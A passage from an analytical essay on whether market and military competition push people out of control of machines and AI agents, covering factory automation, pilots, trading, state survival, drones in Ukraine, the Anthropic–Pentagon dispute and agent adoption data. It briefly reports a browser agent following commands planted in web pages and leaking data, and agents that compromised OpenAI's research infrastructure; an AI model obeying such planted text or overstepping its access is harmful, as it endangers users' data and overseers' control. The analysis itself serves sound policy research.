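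Kuttner also claimed that such workshops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so by then large employers were no keener on numerical control than small ones. This is evidence against the view that numerical control later spread mainly because employers wanted to control workers, since one would expect that motive to be stronger in big factories. It does not contradict Noble's account of the 1950s.

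If Noble is right about that decade, managers may prefer machines that need fewer skilled people even when competition doesn't force them to. This would support the prediction that autonomy spreads but weaken the selection arguments' explanation of why. Unions also mattered, since Boustan and colleagues found that the job losses fell mainly on workers outside them, either because unionised firms adopted the machines more slowly or reduced their staff more gradually.

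### Pilots and train drivers

In 1914 the inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while a gyroscopic device kept his aeroplane level. In 1947 an American military transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including take-off and landing, and in 1965 a British airliner made an automatic landing with passengers aboard. As equipment improved, airlines cut the flight crew from as many as five people to two. Pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member, the flight engineer, until a US presidential task force decided in 1981 that flying with two pilots was safe enough.

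Large airliners have kept two pilots ever since. In 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator concluded that researchers had not shown that leaving one pilot alone at the controls while the other rested would be as safe as current practice. The saving would also be modest. If two pilots cost $600 an hour and the aeroplane carries 150 people, the pilots cost $4 per passenger per hour. In the earlier rule for when to drop a check, c is small and L, the loss from a crash, is enormous.

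*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that pilots may no longer make flying safer, since human error now causes most accidents. Pilots can turn a small fault into a disaster. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France airliner disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed sensors, and the crew stalled a flyable aeroplane, killing all 228 people aboard. But accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. A working group of American regulators and industry experts reported in 2013 that crews dealt with a malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Most of these malfunctions would not have led to a crash, so the figure doesn't measure how many lives pilots save, but it does show that a count of accidents isn't enough to judge whether pilots make flying safer.

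Trains should be easier to automate, because they can't leave the track. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, but a member of staff still rides in every cab to close the doors and start the train. New York had tried an automatic shuttle in 1962, but the union insisted on a standby driver. Kobe in Japan and Lille in France opened lines with nobody in the cab in the early 1980s. By 2018 such lines made up about 1,000 of the world's roughly 14,000 kilometres of metro.

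City governments run most metros and have little reason to fear a competitor. The pace of automation also depends on the track, because building a new line with platform barriers is much easier than adding them to an old line while it carries passengers. The mining company Rio Tinto, which competes in a world market, began running driverless ore trains in Western Australia in 2018. It owned the railway, and the trains cross nearly empty country, where they could endanger few people.

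### Chess partners

Advocates of the selection argument prefer examples in which machines replaced people faster. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers finished ahead of teams with grandmasters to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines.

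According to Gwern, people's contribution then shrank. From around 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people were eventually left with little to do except prepare opening moves. He is right that their contribution shrank, but his date may be too early. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a similar tournament in 2014, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42. These totals are weak evidence because they don't account for how many of each took part, but they don't suggest that people had already become a handicap. A person can now add very little, because programs have since improved so much that almost every game in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use them, ends in a draw.

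Few jobs are like chess, where the rules settle who won and a program can lose a million practice games with almost no harm. Even in chess, professionals still play each other because audiences prefer to watch people. Programs displaced their human partners only in contests where the quality of the moves was all that mattered.

### High-frequency trading and Knight Capital

Stock trading is the best case for Gwern's argument about delay. In January 2005, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled many orders, and the exchange took about ten seconds to fill a small one. It handled 79% of the trading in its listed stocks. By October 2009 it filled small orders in under a second, but its share of that trading had fallen to 25%. By then high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for more than half of American stock trading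 by most estimates.

Even here, competition was not the only cause. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, adopted a rule that protected an exchange's quoted prices from being bypassed only if a computer could accept them immediately. An exchange that relied on people to answer therefore lost business partly because of the rule. But speed was also valuable apart from the rule, because a trader who reacts a millisecond late may lose a bargain to someone else.

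On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because no firm of this kind could stay profitable with many people in the loop, and people outside the loop struggle to diagnose a fault before losses mount.

The regulator's investigation suggests a different lesson, because it found mistakes by staff as well as missing safeguards. A technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last, where an instruction meant for the new program activated an obsolete one. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the obsolete program sent millions of orders to the market. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no automatic limit that would have stopped trading as its unwanted holdings grew. Its system sent staff 97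 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it, by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

None of the missing precautions would have required a person to approve each trade. For example, a colleague could have checked the eighth server the night before without delaying any orders. Competition on speed gives firms much less reason to remove people from slow decisions, such as when to install a program and how much it may lose, than from fast ones. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year. All the successful firms in the industry were automated, and Knight lost out to them because it was careless about automation.

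### What hastened or delayed the removal of people

Trading changed within about five years, while telephone switching and lifts took decades. Trading is the only one of these cases in which people could not act fast enough to compete, but other conditions also favoured automation. A single bad trade usually costs little, profit is easy to measure, and exchanges already received many orders electronically. With so few cases, we can't tell how much each condition contributed.

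Comparing similar machines helps a little to explain why some lost their human operators before others. Lifts and metro trains both carry passengers along a fixed path, but a lift runs in a closed shaft while an old metro line has open platforms. Operators disappeared sooner or more completely where the surroundings were closed or empty, as in lift shafts and on the ore railway. Public trust was a separate obstacle, since tenants distrusted automatic lifts that already worked. Unions delayed the change in several industries, although the strike of 1945 made lift operators look like a risk. Legal responsibility mattered most where one error could kill many people.

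The choice of cases probably exaggerates how often machines displace people. Historians write about the telephone exchange and the lift because the operators disappeared. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, started instead from the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. By 2010 many had gone, often because demand for their services had declined, but only the lift operator had disappeared mainly because of automation.

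Bessen's count is a useful corrective, but it measures the loss of whole occupations, which is narrower than the spread of autonomy. He notes that 19th-century machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers increased because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. His count also ends in 2010, when computers could do far fewer tasks than they can now. It is better evidence that machines rarely replaced whole occupations in the past than that this will remain rare.

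Hardly any of these machines had open-ended goals. A telephone switch completed the connection that the caller dialled, and a machine tool repeated a programmed cut. An autopilot adjusts to the wind but doesn't choose the destination. Chess programs plan far ahead, but only to win under fixed rules. Trading programs come closest to having open-ended goals, because they pursue profit as prices change, but their owners limit what they trade and how much they risk. Having such narrow tasks may even have made it easier to remove people, since owners could check in advance what the machines would do. The histories therefore don't support the further prediction that firms which stop approving each action will go on to let machines choose the goals.

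## How strongly military competition selects among weapons

A state that refuses a better weapon may lose a war, which is a greater risk than the loss of some customers that a telephone company faced if it kept its operators. Someone who doubts that markets select strongly might therefore still expect military competition to do so. The most careful version of this view is the "military-economic adaptationism" that the political scientist Allan Dafoe set out in 2015. He argued that military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions societies can keep. In his account, societies that reject a useful technology tend either to adopt it eventually or to lose ground to those that have it.

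Dafoe argued that people who think technology follows its own course and people who think society shapes it can each be right under certain conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. A historian studying how one army chose a rifle will find personal feuds, budgets and accidents, while someone comparing the European armies of 1500 with those of 1900 will find that all of them gave up the pike. Selection also depends on competitive pressure, so it should be weak in an isolated society or for a technology that confers little advantage.

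Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, had already described the gentler of the two routes, imitation, in 1979. Because no world government protects them, states watch their rivals and copy whatever succeeds. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, the main continental powers and Japan copied its system of military staff officers. Britain and the United States didn't, and Waltz's explanation was that they were outside the immediate arena of competition. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to test if every state that fails to copy is counted as outside the arena.

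If states are the units in the Price equation, the elimination of states belongs to the selection part and copying by states belongs to the redesign part. The distinction matters for AI because copying requires a government's decision, and governments can bargain with one another over such decisions.

### How often states disappear

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher of Fazal's book *State Death*. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) puts the rate between 1816 and 1945 at one death every three years, when the world had about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at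 some point.

With about 65 states, one death every three years gave each state roughly a 0.5% chance of dying in any year, or 2.5% over five years. Even in an age of conquest, states were eliminated far more slowly than new firms, about half of which don't last five years. Suppose that rejecting some weapon doubled a state's annual risk to 1%. After 50 years, 61% of the states without the weapon would still exist, compared with 78% of the others. Selection that strong could change the world greatly over several centuries, but it would have little effect during one government's term.

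State deaths also do little to select for good weapons when they depend on a state's location. Fazal found that the states most likely to die were buffers between two rivals that each feared the other would seize the territory first. Once she allowed for such factors, the relationship between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous". Poland disappeared in 1795 after Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided it among themselves, in large part because it lay between them.

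Overall power is a crude measure of technology, however, and a list of recognised states omits many of the societies that European armies conquered with better guns. Those conquests are probably the best evidence for elimination. Douglas Lemke has extended the count to groups that hold territory without being recognised as states. According to a summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, he found that defeat raises the risk of death for these groups, as it does for states, and that their death rates since 1945 appear to have fallen more than those of sovereign states.

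Early modern Europe is the usual example of war eliminating weak states. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that the continent had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918, a net loss of about 0.5% a year. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, matched records of wars to maps of borders between 1490 and 1790. They found that war contributed strongly to the great powers' expansion, but found little support for a "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest. Weak states could survive by finding allies or sheltering behind mountains. Scott Abramson, whose border data they used, had found that larger states were more likely to perish than smaller ones. Cederman's team replied that Abramson had not linked state sizes to actual wars. Their study is the better test of whether war moved borders, but neither study shows that the survivors had better weapons.

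Since 1945 violent state death has almost stopped. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, but a coalition reversed Iraq's seizure of Kuwait within months. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States had its own reasons to enforce, and also mentions nuclear weapons and trade. The norm is weaker than the rarity of state death suggests, because states still seize parts of one another's territory. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) reports that attempts to do this remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also showed that a government can still have good reason to fear losing its whole country.

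Few governments since 1945 have faced the kind of choice Hendrycks imagines, between risky AI and certain defeat. Fear of facing it can still influence what they buy, but that fear rests on a judgement about their enemies, which can be wrong.

### Who copies a new weapon

Rivalry does seem to make states adopt technology faster. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders promote new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. In about 200 years of data, they found that countries adopted technologies sooner when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. The finding supports Waltz and covers civilian technologies as well as weapons.

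But many states don't copy. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the differences by how much money a state needs to buy or build the weapon and how much it must change its recruitment, training and operations. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, other rich navies could follow within a few years, since they already had crews and admirals who knew how to use battleships. Aircraft carriers spread to far fewer navies, because they required both large sums and a new kind of officer. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet the Provisional IRA, which had long experience of other methods, never took it up, though some newer groups did. States that can't adopt an innovation often look for an ally that can.

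If this theory is right, military AI should spread unevenly. A small drone costs a few hundred dollars and software costs almost nothing to copy, so most armies will be able to afford simple autonomous weapons. Reorganising a force around them is harder. Horowitz distinguishes the rapid spread of uncrewed technology from armed forces' ability to adopt it.

The longest record comes from Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*. They used Seshat, a databank of historical societies, to follow military technology in ten major regions over almost 10,000 years, ending with the Industrial Revolution. For each society they recorded which metals, weapons, armour, war animals and fortifications it had. They then tested which conditions predicted later change:

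| Predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| World population | Strong |
| Connections between regions | Strong |
| Enabling advances, such as iron-working and horse riding | Strong |
| A state's own population | No major role |
| Its territory | No major role |
| Sophistication of its government | No major role |

The importance of connections suggests that most societies got their weapons from elsewhere, as cornet makers got their valves. The weakness of the state-level factors counts against the idea that large, well-run states drove the process and the rest followed. World population is harder to interpret because both it and the stock of weapons grew over most of the period. The study also can't show how much fear contributed, since iron swords would spread faster between connected regions whether kings copied them in alarm or merchants sold them. Finally, the study lists the weapons a society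 had but not how it used them, and how weapons are used matters most for autonomy.

### How American services chose their drones

Choices are easier to see in studies of particular weapons. In their 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald examine why the United States acquired the uncrewed weapons it did. They became interested in the question at a Marine base, where marines were describing how little they trusted drones to strike close to their own troops. One of them then said that they might not like it, "but unmanned is inevitable."

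Schneider and MacDonald reject two simple explanations, that armed forces buy whatever technology makes possible and that they buy whatever they can afford. Neither explains why the United States invested more in remotely piloted aircraft than in long-range missiles, why it did so little to improve its naval mines, or why the Air Force, a service run by pilots, led the way in removing pilots from aircraft. They also don't explain how the US Navy responded to the First World War, in which German and Austro-Hungarian submarines armed with torpedoes sank almost 5,000 merchant ships. The Navy let its own work on torpedoes and mines decline for 20 years because it preferred aircraft, submarines and carriers, and it entered the Second World War with few torpedoes, many of them faulty.

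They prefer to explain the choice of weapons by what officials believed, above all that technology periodically revolutionises war and that the American public won't tolerate casualties, and by how the services saw themselves. Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon office for four decades, spread the belief in technological revolutions by cultivating junior staff who later rose to senior posts. Each service then accepted or resisted each weapon according to its idea of its own purpose.

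Reviewers think the book gives too little weight to events. Carl Rhodes, in a review for the Australian Army, points out that the Predator drone, though not especially advanced, could watch a place for longer than any crew could stay awake, which commanders hunting insurgents needed. Wes Hutto, reviewing the book for Air University Press, finds that the wars in Vietnam, the Gulf and Afghanistan often seem to drive the story, while advocates of a particular weapon succeed only if it suits the circumstances. Robert Coventry (2026), in a review for the CIA's journal, complains that the book barely discusses the CIA, which pioneered the Predator and had a quite different culture from the military services.

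These objections are consistent with the book's evidence if selection is strong in war and weak in peace. Rhodes comes close to saying this when he writes that wartime adaptation is often the more decisive, while culture and procurement matter more in peacetime. Schneider and MacDonald conclude that the American drone fleet is poorly suited to a war like Ukraine's, where cheap weapons in large numbers are more useful. The United States, despite having the world's largest military budget, could buy the wrong drones for 20 years because no strong enemy was testing them.

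The marine's remark also shows how belief in the selection argument can make it come true. Hutto notes that officers who think uncrewed weapons are inevitable stop arguing about whether to buy them. Heads of state can do the same on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world." A rival who believes this will race to develop AI, even if the prediction is false.

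### Weapons that states gave up

Japan is the standard example of a society rejecting a superior weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in great numbers. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, the country largely went back to the sword, partly because warriors disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a samurai.

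Historians of Japan doubt much of this. The shoguns restricted guns but didn't abolish them. Regional lords kept them in their arsenals, samurai studied gunnery, and villagers owned large numbers to keep boar and deer off their crops. Stephen Morillo also questions the gun's original importance. In *Guns and Government*, which compares Japan with Europe, he argues that stronger government did more than firearms to change how Japanese armies fought, since lords were already raising big infantry forces before the Portuguese arrived.

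Japanese guns did stop improving under the shogunate, and the simplest explanation is that Japan had nobody to fight. Howell (2024) notes in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* that the war accompanying the shogunate's fall was Japan's first large-scale conflict in two centuries. Once American warships appeared in 1853, Japanese leaders hurried to buy modern weapons. The Japanese case therefore supports Dafoe's argument more than it refutes it, though it also shows that a country can neglect a useful weapon for a very long time if its rivals leave it alone.

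Biological weapons are a better case of restraint between active enemies. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a programme employing tens of thousands of people. For about 20 years the United States did without a weapon that its chief rival was developing, and it came to no harm. But it gave up little, because germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. States find it easiest to renounce weapons they can't control, which is mildly encouraging about uncontrollable AI, provided that its owners recognise in time that they can't control it.

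Anti-personnel landmines show how restraint can fail. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty against them, mostly because mines keep killing civilians after a war ends. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided to leave. Mines help a small army defend a long frontier, and these governments had come to think they might soon need to do that. Most members have no such neighbour and stayed in the treaty.

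### Jamming and drone pilots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine puts weapons under the strongest selection now observable. Both sides lose drones by the thousand, see quickly which ones work, and modify the next batch. At the start of the war, pilots flew most small attack drones by watching a video feed. Jamming breaks the radio link, often in the last moments of the flight, when the drone is low and the signal is weakest.

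A rough comparison gives the conditions under which onboard guidance is worth having. Let a be the chance that a pilot hits the target if the link holds, j the chance that jamming breaks it, and b the chance that the drone hits the target by itself. Guidance wins when

b > a × (1 − j)

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the pilot is better as long as jamming succeeds less than 37.5% of the time. Above that rate, the autonomous weapon is better even though it is less accurate. Its advantage here is that it doesn't need a link to a person, which jamming can cut, whereas Gwern's argument about delay is that the person is too slow.

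Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised drones' success rates in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. At a 75% success rate, an army needs an average of 1.3 drones for each hit, compared with nearly seven at 15%. The figures will vary with the target and the defences, but a gap that large explains why units want the software.

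Pilots are also scarce, because they need training and the enemy hunts them. If one person can direct four drones that each hit half the time, that person averages two hits, while a pilot flying a single drone would average at most 0.8. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let small groups of drones coordinate an attack among themselves after people picked the target.

However, the same pressure also produced a rival solution that keeps the pilot in control. From 2024 both armies flew drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the video and can't be jammed. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it needs no clever software. Jamming selects for drones that work under jamming, and autonomy is one way to do that. The most common form of autonomy was also narrow. The pilot chose a vehicle on the screen, and the software kept the drone pointed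 at it for the last stretch.

### Rules, and the dispute over Claude

American policy doesn't forbid weapons that select their own targets. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on the subject requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain weapons before anyone develops or fields them. The directive leaves open what level is appropriate, and a commander could satisfy the requirement by judging carefully where and when to release a weapon that then acts alone.

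Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, and the Secretary-General has asked for a binding treaty by 2026. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement that nearly every other country wants. The countries whose restraint would matter most are also the most likely to stay out, like the unrestrained 1% of developers in the earlier calculation.

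A supplier can also restrict military use of its products. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, Anthropic sold its Claude models for national security work but prohibited their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

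Courts have since disagreed about this. In August a federal judge in California called the government's action "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.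 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

In this episode, a military customer clearly selected against restraint. That fits the premise that AI with weaker side-constraints will spread, at least within armed forces. But no enemy forced the choice. An official set a contract term and a deadline, a judge found that he wanted to punish the company, and another court could still reverse the result. The exclusion also covers only the department's systems and its contractors' work on them, so it doesn't extend to Claude's other users.

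### Obedience and open-ended goals

The department's stated complaint was that Claude might not do what it was told. Commanders who insist on obedience will reject a model that refuses an order because of its maker's principles, and they have at least as much reason to reject one that pursues its own aims. As with the retailer and its price-fixing AI, this pressure removes protections for outsiders but leaves those for the owner in place. Breeders of fighting dogs similarly wanted animals that were savage to opponents and safe to handle.

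Whether it also works against open-ended goals depends on what a weapon does by itself. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, explains in Schneider and MacDonald's podcast that people use "autonomy" to mean three things: how far a person can intervene, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. A pilot may be unable to recall a homing missile after firing it, but the pilot chose its target. Israel's Harpy drone searches a wide area for enemy radars that nobody has individually selected. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that flew towards the last known position of Soviet ships and then searched for them. The Navy retired it in the 1990s.

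Even the Harpy has a narrow goal. It searches for one kind of signal for a few hours and destroys itself on finding it. A landmine is out of human control for decades and has no goal. The most widespread weapons that attack without human approval are thus among the least goal-directed, and jamming gives an army no reason to let a drone choose the war's aims.

Commanders have also restricted the autonomy of weapons when it hurt their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Operators had relied heavily on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and the army then restricted how the batteries could fire. The error did quick and obvious harm to the people who had chosen the weapon.

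Armies do, however, give people broad goals. Many train officers to act on a commander's intention when orders can't reach them or plans go wrong. An officer told to hold a valley can choose how to do it, and she is still obedient as long as she stops when told. An AI that plans an air campaign could have similar freedom, and an army whose staff took days to produce a plan would feel pressure to match an enemy whose software took minutes. The demand for obedience therefore selects against AI that would keep pursuing a goal after being ordered to stop, but not against AI with broad goals as such.

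Lost communications make even that protection uncertain. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant sent to a Philippine island in 1944 with orders to keep fighting, did so until 1974, when his former commander flew out and relieved him. He was obeying the last order he had accepted. An AI designed to ignore jamming and forged messages could have the same difficulty recognising a genuine ceasefire. Designers can reduce the danger with a time limit or a boundary, as they do for some mines that deactivate themselves, and this usually reduces fighting power only slightly.

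Commanders also need failures to learn from when they select weapons. An army can learn from thousands of attack drones in a month, so it will find out if they strike the wrong vehicles. Hardly any general has fought a major war with an AI planning it, and an exercise may not reveal how such a system would behave when it was losing. Battle therefore corrects small weapons with narrow tasks fastest. Armies will have to rely on peacetime judgement for the systems most likely to receive broad goals, and such judgement left the US Navy with bad torpedoes.

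## Why AI agents are spreading now

No enemy forces businesses to adopt AI agents, yet many have adopted them since 2024. Some suppliers publish figures on how people use these agents, so researchers can ask how much of this growth in adoption comes from competition.

### How far agents have spread

Evidence on the spread of agents is fragmentary because each supplier sees only its own traffic. The best record of products is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30 widely used agents on sale at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, make changes on a computer and cope with vague instructions. Developers had launched 24 of the 30, or given them major agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. The index also cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least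 experimenting with agents. An experiment can mean one employee's trial, so the survey measures interest better than use.

Programmers have adopted AI agents the most. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People in computing and mathematical jobs were the largest group of users, followed by people in business and finance. Outside software, use grew fastest among managers, salespeople and lawyers. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%.

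Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) also covers agents that other companies built on Claude. It samples almost a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and customer service, sales and finance for no more than a few per cent each. Counting actions exaggerates software's lead, because a programming job with 200 file edits counts 200 times, while sending one email counts once.

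Most agents still work alone only briefly. In Claude Code, a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, while the longest turns grew. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as new users arrived.

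Use is much heavier inside the companies that make the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time the staff worked. Running time does not measure output, because one researcher can run four agents at once and discard what three of them produce.

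### Switching, copying, foresight and technical progress

At least four processes could be behind this growth, and each would leave different evidence.

| Process | Part of the Price equation | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers switch to suppliers with more agentic products | Selection | Those suppliers gain market share, and customers give autonomy as the reason |
| Firms copy their rivals' agents | Redesign | Firms add a feature soon after a rival succeeds with it |
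| Developers foresee demand | Redesign | Firms build agents before customers ask for them or rivals profit from them |
| Technical progress makes agents workable | Either | Agents succeed more often at the same tasks, and use rises afterwards |

There is some evidence that customers switch suppliers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Anthropic's lead was largest in programming, where agents are most common. But customers may have moved because Anthropic's Claude wrote better code, regardless of whether it could work alone. Menlo also found that only 11% of the customers it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

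Even a large shift in market share between suppliers can contribute little to the growth of agents. Suppose two suppliers start with half the market each, and agents do 30% of the work at the first and 10% at the second. A year later, the first supplier has 60% of the market, and agents do 60% of the work there and 40% at the second. Across the whole market, the share of work done by agents has risen from 20% to 52%. Under the formula economists use to split productivity growth, the shift in market share accounts for only two of those 32 percentage points, and changes within each supplier account for the other 30. Selection among suppliers matters a great deal only if some of them hold back from using agents while others don't.

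Most leading suppliers have released agents. ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity are clear cases of redesign. Both appeared in 2022 as products that answered questions, and their makers added agents later. Staufer and colleagues also found that nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different companies. Customers of these products can change models without changing products, so a count of products would miss some of the switching among models.

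The sequence of releases suggests copying. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI followed with a similar tool in April, and Google released another in June. But three companies with similar models could have had the same idea independently, as people do with the cultural forms Sperber describes. Copying is better documented for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools that Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and by the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products in the Index supported it. A model that can reach a calendar or a payment system is easier to turn into an agent, so the protocol helped agents spread across the industry.

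Developers also build agents before anyone is buying them. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It now says it has reached that goal and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody was selling such a product, so OpenAI can't have been responding to a rival's sales. It may have acted from foresight or from fear that a rival would build one first, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing why managers approved the project.

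The evidence for technical progress is stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents working without human help complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

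An increase of that size can make delegation worthwhile where it wasn't before. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. The researcher saves the three hours only if the agent succeeds. At a 23% success rate, the average saving is 41 minutes, slightly less than the 45 minutes spent. At 46%, it is 83 minutes, nearly twice the time spent. Researchers would start using agents for such tasks even if OpenAI had no competitors.

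OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents. Progress is also uneven. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that required watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that required writing the code that runs finished models.

Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain why the longest turns in Claude Code have grown longer, because the turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new release. It concludes that existing models could work with more autonomy than people give them. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because turns could also lengthen smoothly if each release brought a jump in ability but users took weeks to trust the new model.

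On this evidence, the growth in agents comes more from redesign, which better models made possible, than from customers switching. Competition may still have driven much of that redesign. But the evidence on switching is thin, and Menlo's figures predate most of the growth in agents.

### Do cautious suppliers lose customers?

If competition selects for autonomy, suppliers who restrict their agents should lose customers to suppliers who don't. The fairest test would compare two products that differ in little else, and the Index by Staufer and colleagues describes a promising pair. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Perplexity's web browser, Comet, works by itself once the user has given it a task. But the Index doesn't record how many customers each product has won from the other, so it can't show whether autonomy attracts them.

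It does record some problems with Comet's approach. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could follow commands planted in the text of a web page, and that some attacks could extract data from services connected to it. Amazon also threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and an agent that shops without asking is less useful if the largest shops refuse to deal with it.

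Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action, yet its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The cautious default did not prevent growth, but this is a weaker test because users who wanted more autonomy could turn approval off instead of leaving.

OpenAI imposed a stricter limit on its own staff after finding preliminary evidence in early August that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. It confined the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the computers. Customers might abandon a restricted supplier just as quickly. However, these researchers were choosing among one company's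 models, and the restriction concerned security, not approval of the model's actions.

A leading company can tolerate some delay, as OpenAI showed that same summer. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Its managers would hardly have done that if they thought any lost time was fatal. But a two-week pause is little evidence that a company could hold back for a year.

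The US defence department's break with Anthropic is still the clearest case of a customer rejecting a supplier for its restrictions. The Index and the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI contain no comparable case from ordinary business, but none of them was designed to find one. The prediction therefore remains largely untested in ordinary business, where most customers are.

### Do people stop approving actions?

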